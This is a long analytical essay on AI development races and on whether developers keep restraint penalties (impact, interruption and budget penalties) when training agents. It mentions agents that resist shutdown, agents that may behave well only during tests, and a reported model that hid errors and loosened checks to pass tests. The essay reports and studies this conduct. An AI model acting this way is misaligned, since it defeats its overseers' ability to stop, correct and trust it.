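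A leader can slow down to improve safety, but its lead won't last long if its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead. If it paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale used here. If both then race, the leader earns 0.340 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If both pace from then on, it earns 0.370. Whether the leader gains by slowing down therefore depends on what the rival does after catching up.

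The firms can sustain pacing by both threatening to race forever if either firm ever speeds up. A firm that speeds up then gets a payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.400. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a much wider range of profit functions. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to a joint race at every later capability level. However, rivals must see a departure quickly, since a firm that can hide its progress builds up a lead before anyone responds.

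The firms also have to start in time. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms that have already passed the threshold will wait for safety only if they are no more than about 0.06 units past it. Firms at full speed cover that distance in about seven months, while safety would take 15. If the firms are further ahead, they do better to keep racing. Cooperating firms also don't always choose the safe path. When they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

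The threat also requires that a firm can start racing again. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never resume, and the hazard lasts only while somebody is still developing. Suppose profits follow the formula above and the hazard rises steadily. Both firms would be better off stopping when the hazard reached α − β, or 1, but they continue until it reaches α, or 2, because a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival for continuing. Restraint penalties suit the threat to resume racing well, since a developer can drop or restore them from one training run to the next.

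The same paper also models firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and suspect that the rival may be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms rarely race forever.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate three similar regions for the online experiment described earlier, assuming that players must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Always Unsafe is the only equilibrium when the maximum setback risk is below 51.5%, always Safe is the only one above 92.1%, and both are equilibria in between. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% were both in the middle region, which might help explain why they behaved so similarly. But the 10% group, well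 inside the Unsafe region, did not behave very differently either.

### From speed to penalties

In agent training, racing means dropping the restraint penalties and pacing means keeping them. If a developer that keeps them can advance safely at 95% of full speed, then g is 0.95 and the model's cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, or about 0.5% and 1% a year on the ten-year scale.

A developer that puts the yearly chance of disaster from an unrestrained race at 0.2% would drop the penalties even if its rival kept them. One that puts it at 0.7% would keep them if it trusted its rival to do the same. At 2%, a developer with a lead would keep them for a time even if its rival had dropped them. If racing doubled profits every year, a developer would need to put the chance at about 3.4% a year or higher before it would keep the penalties alongside a rival it trusted. These estimates are for a disaster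 that ends the whole industry's profits, not one that hurts a single developer.

The racing model is an imperfect fit for the choice to drop a safety penalty. Firms in the model choose only their speed, so two equally capable firms are equally dangerous. But an agent trained without an interruption penalty may be more dangerous than an equally capable one trained with it. If so, dropping the penalty raises both capability and the danger at any given capability, and a joint decision to keep it prevents more harm than one to slow down by the same amount.

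A developer may also gain less by dropping a penalty than by racing. A firm that paces itself at half speed falls further behind a racing rival every year, but a penalty that leaves each new agent two weeks behind an unpenalised version may never set the developer back by more than those two weeks, however long the race lasts.

The model also assumes that only the leading firm creates risk, so a leader at the threshold is safe while its rival catches up. If the risk depends instead on the least restrained agent, as in Polborn's model, a less capable developer could cause a disaster while trailing the leader. There are then no conditions under which a leader holds back alone, although the threat of a race can still sustain joint restraint.

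### A leader and a laggard

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other but differ only in how much progress they have made. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a simpler model but covers unequal races in more detail. Two states each choose once whether to race to develop superintelligence or pause its development, where superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The chance of a disaster that harms both states is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

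The leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its capability lead and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. This is a logistic contest function, in which a larger lead makes winning more likely but never certain. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 units of capability. With σ at 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance from 50% to about 82% if the two start level.

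A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster brings a loss of C, which can exceed 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. Each cell gives the lowest C at which the state prefers to pause.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
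|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the states are level, the model again has three regions. Both states race if the loss from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the prize, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times. In between, each does best by matching the other. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers these cutoffs to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, since extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

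With a lead of 0.2, trust is no longer needed. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". If C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too. Whether both pause therefore depends on how much the laggard fears a disaster. This account may describe the penalties better than Fudenberg and Koh's patient leader, who can wait safely while its rival catches up.

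Racing in this model adds 0.15 units of capability and 15 percentage points of risk, because both come from the same safety level. For the penalties, it makes sense to separate the capability gained by dropping them, k, from the added risk, h, though the paper does not do this. Suppose the developers are level, σ is 0.1 and k is 0.03. If h is 15%, each developer keeps the penalties whatever its rival does, even when a disaster is no worse for it than losing. If h is 1%, joint restraint is stable only when the harm from a disaster is at least 12 times the value of the prize, and a developer whose rival has dropped the penalties keeps its own only when the harm is more than 16 times that value. As in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' race, a small danger does less to protect restraint than a large one.

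### Whether fear of disaster slows a race at all

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy. A player compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting its rival do so. If deployment causes a disaster with probability 1 − π, and each player loses D in a disaster, both payoffs contain the term −(1 − π)D. This term cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize and the cost of investment.

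This argument works if somebody is going to deploy anyway, at the same time and with the same risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms can instead choose not to pass the safety threshold. The disagreement is therefore about whether one developer's restraint can affect what the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it can. They argue informally that racing is in no country's interest, because it raises the risk of losing control of AI or of a preventive war, and winning may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. They accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible.

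Even if one developer's restraint encourages restraint in others, developers may rate the risk too low. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9, but one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms believes it is 0.3. That firm expects a payoff of 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. Even if its rival knows the true hazard, the rival's best reply is to race too, and both end up with 0.345. The threat of a race doesn't deter a firm that would welcome one, so a single optimistic developer is enough to break the arrangement.

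Accurate beliefs would not fully solve the problem, because these firms count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. In the moratorium model, C is the same known number for both states, and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work. To show that people have become more worried, it cites a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. These are weak evidence of what a developer believes about its own agents.

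Greater worry about disaster can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.95 and its rival's with probability 0.90, the disaster terms no longer cancel. The developer gains an extra 0.05 × D from deploying first, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a "saviour premium". This premium grows with D, the severity of the disaster, and so does the developer's reason to hurry. A developer that thinks its safety penalties are better than its rivals' might weaken its own to stay ahead and still believe it was making the world safer.

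The public statements of AI companies fit both the middle region and a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Firms in either situation would welcome a pause that bound everyone, but only those in the middle region would keep to it voluntarily once their rivals had slowed down.

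What a company gives up is better evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. No safety incident forced the delay, and Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to do the same. But smaller-scale research continued, which made up some of the lost time. The delay also concerned the pace of development, so it doesn't show that any company would keep a penalty in its agents' training that put it at a disadvantage. Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

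## The view that only a common rule works

A developer that keeps its penalties while its rivals drop theirs is less likely to win the race and may barely reduce the danger. In the extended race model with five developers, e = 1, h = 0.1 and a relative capability cost of 5%, all five drop the penalties. If one developer keeps them anyway, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 15.5%. Keeping them prevents disaster only if that developer wins, so the chance of disaster falls from 10% to about 8.5%. If a rule made all five keep the penalties, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

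A common rule, a single limit that binds every developer, would therefore prevent more than six times as much risk as the lone developer does. The difference is even larger in Polborn's model, where any agent on the market can cause the disaster. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that a single company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

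### Why a racing lab refuses to slow down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what a common rule limiting the speed of development would achieve. The calculation covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

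Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. A slower lab therefore knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A disaster at any one of the three labs ruins them all.

Each lab tries to maximise

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + B)

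where H is the total hazard from all three labs, so e^(−H) is the chance that no disaster happens. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish and r is its discount rate, 0.25% a month. B is what the lab keeps even if a rival wins the prize, which is worth three times as much as B. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third.

Let V be the amount by which H falls if all the labs take one more month. Under a common rule, the extra month is worth taking when V is at least r, or 0.25%, since the labs lose only a month's discounting and nobody falls behind. A lab that decides for itself accepts the month only when

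V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start matters (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The first term is three times r because one lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard. The delay also protects its two rivals, but the lab doesn't count that benefit. The second term is the lab's loss from falling a month behind in the contest for the prize.

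With these numbers, labs that race finish in 18 months, while labs following the common rule that is best for them jointly would take 69 months. The table shows the chance of disaster in these and other cases.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
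| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

If one of the three labs slows down alone, it still achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, partly because its rivals slow down a little too. But by Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%.

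In this model, measures other than a common rule can also slow the race. Removing either the contest between labs or their neglect of each other's losses would close much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Gan finds that removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap, while removing it after the neglect closes only 39%, because each force makes the other worse. A windfall clause weakens the contest, and liability makes labs count more of the harm. Such measures would have to be strong, since the risk would still be 49% if a head start mattered half as much.

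The labs would also slow to the pace set by a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

### Results that depend on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chooses the κ that makes this a Nash equilibrium. So the model estimates how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, and how much a common rule would then change, but it doesn't establish that they do.

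If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a smaller but still large benefit. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because a month's delay reduces the risk so little that labs would use more than half their compute for research even if speed had no effect on the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, below that limit. But the survey questions were not about a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous than AI development in general.

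The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into a shorter time, so hurrying avoids more of it. If κ keeps its original value, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows. The labs still race in both cases, but not at the speed that Gan assumed.

The case for a common rule depends more heavily on whether extra time improves safety. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

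The labs in Gan's model also choose their speed once. Gan concludes that they would break a voluntary pledge to slow down, since each would gain by speeding up again. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain such a pledge because each expects its rival to respond if it speeds up. Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change the outcome, so the disagreement between the two views depends largely on whether developers can notice a rival's choice and respond in time.

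### The White House Accord and an audit of training

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties for breaking it and no limit on speed.

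Gan expects audits not to slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up as it did before. Audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety, but safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so labs would race faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

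This result still leaves some hope for the restraint penalties. The fall from 75% to 53.6% is substantial, and an audit can protect the penalties without slowing anyone down if it makes dropping them unprofitable. In the first of the two payoff tables for developers A and B, dropping the penalties raised a developer's payoff by 13 if its rival kept them and by 17 if its rival had dropped them too. If an audit caught a dropped penalty half the time, being caught would have to reduce the developer's payoff by more than 34 for keeping the penalties to be the better choice in both cases.

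Under the accord, a company caught dropping a safety penalty faces no direct punishment. Companies don't have to publish the audit results either, so customers and rivals may never find out. A law could punish violations. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had proposed civil penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. Such a fine would grow as a developer won more of the market by cheating.

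An auditor would also need to check whether a penalty is effective, because a developer can include an impact penalty in the reward function but set its weight, w, close to zero, or choose auxiliary goals that the agent's side effects never affect. The auditor would need the reward function, the training records and tests of the finished agent. A rule could instead set a standard for behaviour, such as how often an agent may avoid a stop, and let developers choose how to meet it. That would serve the penalties' purpose, but an agent might behave well only during tests.

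Written assessments are even easier to game. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring them but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause but outlines a possible law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom describe them in more detail:

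- Companies would assess the risks before they trained or internally deployed an advanced model, as well as before they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
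- The government could stop a model's training or deployment if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference fits the case for a common rule, since a company loses less ground during a long wait when its rivals have to wait too.

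These principles would give the government some control over training, mainly over whether a training run may go ahead. As described, none of them specifies what a reward function must contain, but they could still protect some penalties indirectly. The tests would cover loss of control, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so a developer whose agent evaded shutdown might have to restore the interruption penalty to pass. Evaluators might also notice that a penalty had been removed. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants them to assess training processes as well as finished models.

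The impact penalty would get less protection because the tests concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security. An agent that wiped a power company's servers might fail them, but one that deleted a colleague's booking would not. The budget penalty has little to do with any of these risks.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

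Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, could serve as one measure of capability, but it is nearly useless as a check on the restraint penalties. A developer usually applies such penalties after the model has learned to predict text, so dropping them would leave that earlier score unchanged. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

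Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This could affect the content of training if a particular reward taught agents to hide their actions. But an agent can resist a shutdown openly, and a test of whether people can monitor it would not catch that.

The larger difference between the proposals is who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want standards that the labs agree on. Diario TI notes that their essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limits. In Gan's terms, such an agreement is still a voluntary pledge, even if every lab joins it.

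Neither proposal was a bill when it appeared. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders do have a bill, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. It would bind every American developer, but it would not stop them from dropping the penalties when they train less capable agents.

### Objections to a common rule

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would hand oversight of the whole industry to organisations linked to Anthropic through funding and personal ties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that applies equally to everyone does tend to preserve the leader's position. In Gan's model, labs that comply equally finish in the same order as before.

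Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges the accusation and says that Anthropic has supported regulation despite it. The details of his proposal answer it better. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm caused by its own carelessness, so a weak federal law would not protect Anthropic from either. But this doesn't settle who chooses the evaluators. Having a public agency select and pay them would answer the accusation more fully than letting a company invite its own.

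Even a well-chosen regulator could abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A narrow rule on training penalties would give officials less power to abuse than a general authority to block models, but it would also do less about other dangers.

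Le Pogam also warns that rules aimed only at frontier labs, which can afford "armies of lawyers", let those labs write the rules and shut newcomers out. Fixed costs would add to a newcomer's difficulties, since an audit costing, say, $5 million would take 0.05% of a $10 billion training budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Applying the rule only to the most advanced models, as Amodei proposes, would at least spare a small company these costs until it reached the frontier. In the meantime, it could build its product on a larger developer's model, but the exemption would also let it train that model further without the penalties.

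In Gan's model, the chance of disaster while racing falls from 75% with three labs to 53% with two. A rule that drove out a competitor would therefore count as a safety measure, although the model leaves out the effect on customers and prices. This is a reason to be suspicious of rules that reduce the number of labs.

Companies that wrote the rule themselves may break antitrust law if they agree with competitors to slow down. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A shared standard for safety penalties would probably be easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development, because each company could still decide how much to develop and what to charge.

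The hardest objection concerns foreign rivals. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of models. American companies could then be more careful without falling behind.

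How well this reply works depends on how long the rule delays the takeoff. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Gan's common rule would delay the end of the takeoff by 51 months, far more than that lead. If the delay were limited to 12 months, the chance of disaster would be 47%, and the delay might still use up the whole lead. A strict speed limit therefore needs either much stronger export controls or an agreement with China.

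A rule requiring the restraint penalties would be much easier to reconcile with foreign competition. A two-week delay for each new agent would use up only a small part of even a six-month lead.

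## How much capability the penalties cost

The two-week delay is an assumption, like every other capability loss in the examples so far. Researchers have measured the effects of single penalties on real training runs, mostly with small models, but nobody appears to have tested all three together. With five developers, e = 1 and an added risk of 10%, competition starts to weaken the penalties once they reduce capability by only 2% of the capability spread.

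### Rules against destructive actions

Early impact penalties compared the world after an action with the world if the agent had done nothing. Under relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, an agent loses reward when it makes other states harder to reach. Breaking a vase is penalized because no later action can restore it. Turner and colleagues instead scored impact by which goals the agent could still achieve, a method called attainable utility preservation. In 2020 Turner and others tested it in SafeLife, a set of larger game worlds, and reported fewer side effects with modest overhead. Both methods require estimating what the agent could still do after each action, which is hard when the agent controls a real computer.

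Li and Shi avoid that estimate by writing rules. Before each action, a program checks the state of the system and the agent's next action. It deducts points from the text of an action that breaks a rule, for example by wiping a directory, and adds points when an action meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The method scales these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates. It also shows the model a few scripted examples of good behaviour early on, and phases out the rule scores once the agent complies.

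A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on TerminalBench five times with the penalty and five times without it. The table gives the average and standard deviation across runs.

| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The fall in violations is large and clear, and the agent did not achieve it by becoming passive. The effect on capability is much less certain. Li and Shi treat the two success rates as equal because the 2.5-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs. But with only five runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval stretches from a loss of about 12 points, the model's entire success rate, to a gain of about 7. Narrowing it to two points either way would take roughly 90 runs of each kind. The model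 also fails nine tasks in ten, so it has little success to lose, and Li and Shi call a test on a more capable model an important next step.

Results were more encouraging on the simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, where models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

The penalty can even help an agent learn. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all score 0, and the training step changes nothing because no attempt beats the average. A penalty still gives attempts that wiped a directory a lower score than those that did not. Li and Shi tested this approach on software bugs that an 8-billion-parameter model could not fix. With the outcome reward alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the rule scores, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of the increase arose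 because the rule scores directly rewarded running tests and editing files, and the model still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

### When the agent stops trying

When Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model on theorem proving using only a penalty for proof steps that produced errors, task success fell to zero, because a model can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. When they added a reward for progress, one of three runs recovered completely and two still collapsed. One risk of a badly designed penalty is therefore losing an entire training run, which an average score can hide.

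Even with an outcome reward, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led an agent in a simulated airline's customer-service department to avoid risky actions altogether, and its performance collapsed within a few training steps. Rules that Li and Shi took from the airline's own policies, such as not modifying a basic-economy reservation, worked better but still limited the agent's gains. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.50 over 20 steps with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules. The best steps under the rules came close to the best without them, and Li and Shi describe the two as matching in their summary, but the late-training scores differ by 15 points.

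Li and Shi explain that the remaining difficulty in the airline tasks is working out which permitted change the customer wants, and no rule can determine that. A rule about changing reservations can interfere with the agent's work more often than a ban on wiping directories, because the agent is there to change reservations, while few tasks require wiping a directory.

Bojie Li, one of the researchers behind these results, works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes phone calls and settles accounts for customers. The company benefits if restraining an agent turns out to reduce its capability only slightly. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent, Claude Code, planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper while the researchers directed it by voice. Their code is public, but a replication by someone without a product to sell would make the results much more convincing.

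### A softer penalty in a large model

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi uses a milder impact penalty on a far larger scale. Its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models, Flash and the roughly trillion-parameter Pro. In many coding tasks, a separate grading model compares all the attempts and ranks the successful ones, partly on whether they avoided unintended effects outside the task. Training then shifts credit from the lower-ranked successes to the higher-ranked ones.

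Take the office agent's eight attempts at booking a room, where two succeeded and each scored 0.75 above the average. Suppose the grader gives the clean run a quality factor of 1 and the run that deleted a colleague's booking a factor of 0.5. Xiaomi's formula first halves the second run's credit, to 0.375, and then scales both up until they again total 1.5:

- clean run: 0.75 × 1.33 = 1.0
- run that deleted the booking: 0.375 × 1.33 = 0.5

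The agent still learns to delete bookings, but only half as strongly as it learns to find a free room. The method is therefore weaker than a penalty that could push the second run below the average. It also reduces the risk that the agent learns to do nothing, because every successful run still gets some reinforcement.

Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks with and without this grading. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the success rate was hard to keep improving. With it, the success rate kept rising through step 52. Separate audits found that the model trained without the grader increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass tests. The grading therefore seems to have improved capability, but the grader also judged each solution's approach, precision and style, so nobody can tell how much the attention to side effects contributed.

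The grading took 12.7% of the spending on reinforcement learning for Pro, or about $330,000 out of $2.6 million. In Leike's terms this is a development expense, and a rich developer could pay it without making its agent less capable.

### Budgets that improve the agent

Xiaomi also penalises long attempts. The model tries each task 16 times, and if a large enough share of the attempts succeed, training picks a reference length from the successful ones, such as the median. A successful attempt that runs longer then loses

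X × [(length ÷ reference − 1 − δ) ÷ (m − δ)]^γ

where the value in square brackets cannot go below 0 or above 1. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess that goes unpunished, m is the excess at which the deduction stops growing, and γ sets how gently it begins.

Suppose, for illustration, that X is 0.2, δ is 0.1, m is 1 and γ is 1, with a reference length of 100,000 tokens. A successful attempt of 155,000 tokens loses 0.1 and scores 0.9, and one of 200,000 tokens or more scores 0.8. A failed attempt scores 0 at any length, so a long success always beats a failure and the agent gains nothing by giving up early. Tasks that the model rarely solves have no length penalty.

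Xiaomi reports that the penalty improved generalisation and slowed the growth in token use, but gives no comparison figures with that claim. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and its token use still generally increased.

Better measurements come from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. They multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

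reward = task reward × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length)

The average covers all the model's attempts at the same question, so a hard question that needs long answers gets a larger budget. The table shows the results for a model of 1.5 billion parameters at different values of α, the penalty's strength. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and MATH500 is an easier set of problems.

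| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens per AIME answer | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 |
| No length penalty | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 |
| α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 |
| α = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 |
| α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 |
| α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 |
| α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 |

At a penalty strength (α) of 0.33, the penalised model beat the unpenalised one by 5.6 points on AIME with 36% fewer tokens. At a strength of 1, it scored 4.7 points below the unpenalised model, losing half the gain from reinforcement learning. The difference comes from the reward formula. When α is 1, a correct answer earns 0.67 at half the average length and 0.33 at twice the average, while a wrong answer earns 0. Shortening a long correct answer therefore adds about as much reward as getting the long answer right. When α is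 0.33, the same answers earn 0.86, 0.60 and 0, so correctness matters more than length.

A developer can find a suitable penalty strength, α, with a short trial at the start of training. Li and colleagues use one to choose the largest α at which a correct answer of average length almost never earns less than the group's average reward.

They suggest that the penalty helps because long answers spread the reward over many tokens that contribute little. In one of their examples, a skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The penalised model subtracts six full turns, finds 90 degrees left over and answers "east". The unpenalised model reaches the same result, but then repeatedly rechecks it and never gives a final answer.

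Other designs reduce capability much more. In a comparison after 800 training steps, a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens reduced the AIME score from 41.0 to 32.5 but barely changed the MATH500 score. At one setting, a method by Arora and Zanette instead left AIME slightly higher, at 41.3, but reduced MATH500 from 87.2 to 60.5. Its penalty gets harsher when the answers to a question are all of similar length, which happens mostly on easy questions, and the model learned to skip steps it needed.

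Even the better design does not improve every score. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues' penalty raised the AIME score from 57.1 to 60.1, but it lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 42.4 to 41.6 while saving almost a third of the tokens. These tests limited how long a model could reason, whereas an agent's budget may cover tool calls or money. However, Abdelaziz and colleagues also saw a benefit with tool calls, where their model did worse without its budget penalty.

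### The price of not caring how long a run lasts

DReST, the interruption penalty, removes the gain from prolonging a run by paying less each time the agent repeats the same length. Cullen and colleagues tested it in gridworlds where the agent collects coins and can extend the game. Thorstad describes the two scores they used:

usefulness = Σ P(length) × coins collected ÷ most coins possible in a run of that length

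neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

P(length) is the probability that the agent's run has that length. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely, and usefulness is 1 when it does as well as possible in whatever time it has. The DReST agents came close to the maximum on both.

A DReST agent can have near-perfect usefulness and still collect substantially less than an ordinary agent, because the usefulness measure leaves out what the agent gives up by stopping early. If the short game offers one coin and the extended game two, an ordinary agent always extends and collects two. A DReST agent extends half the time and collects 1.5 on average, which is 25% less, although both have a usefulness of 1. If the extended game offered ten coins, the DReST agent would collect 5.5 on average, or 45% less.

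Thorstad points out that the loss, counted in coins, can grow without limit as the longer game offers more. With two possible lengths, however, it can never exceed half of what the ordinary agent collects. Cullen and colleagues accept that their sense of usefulness differs from the everyday one, which the number of coins measures better.

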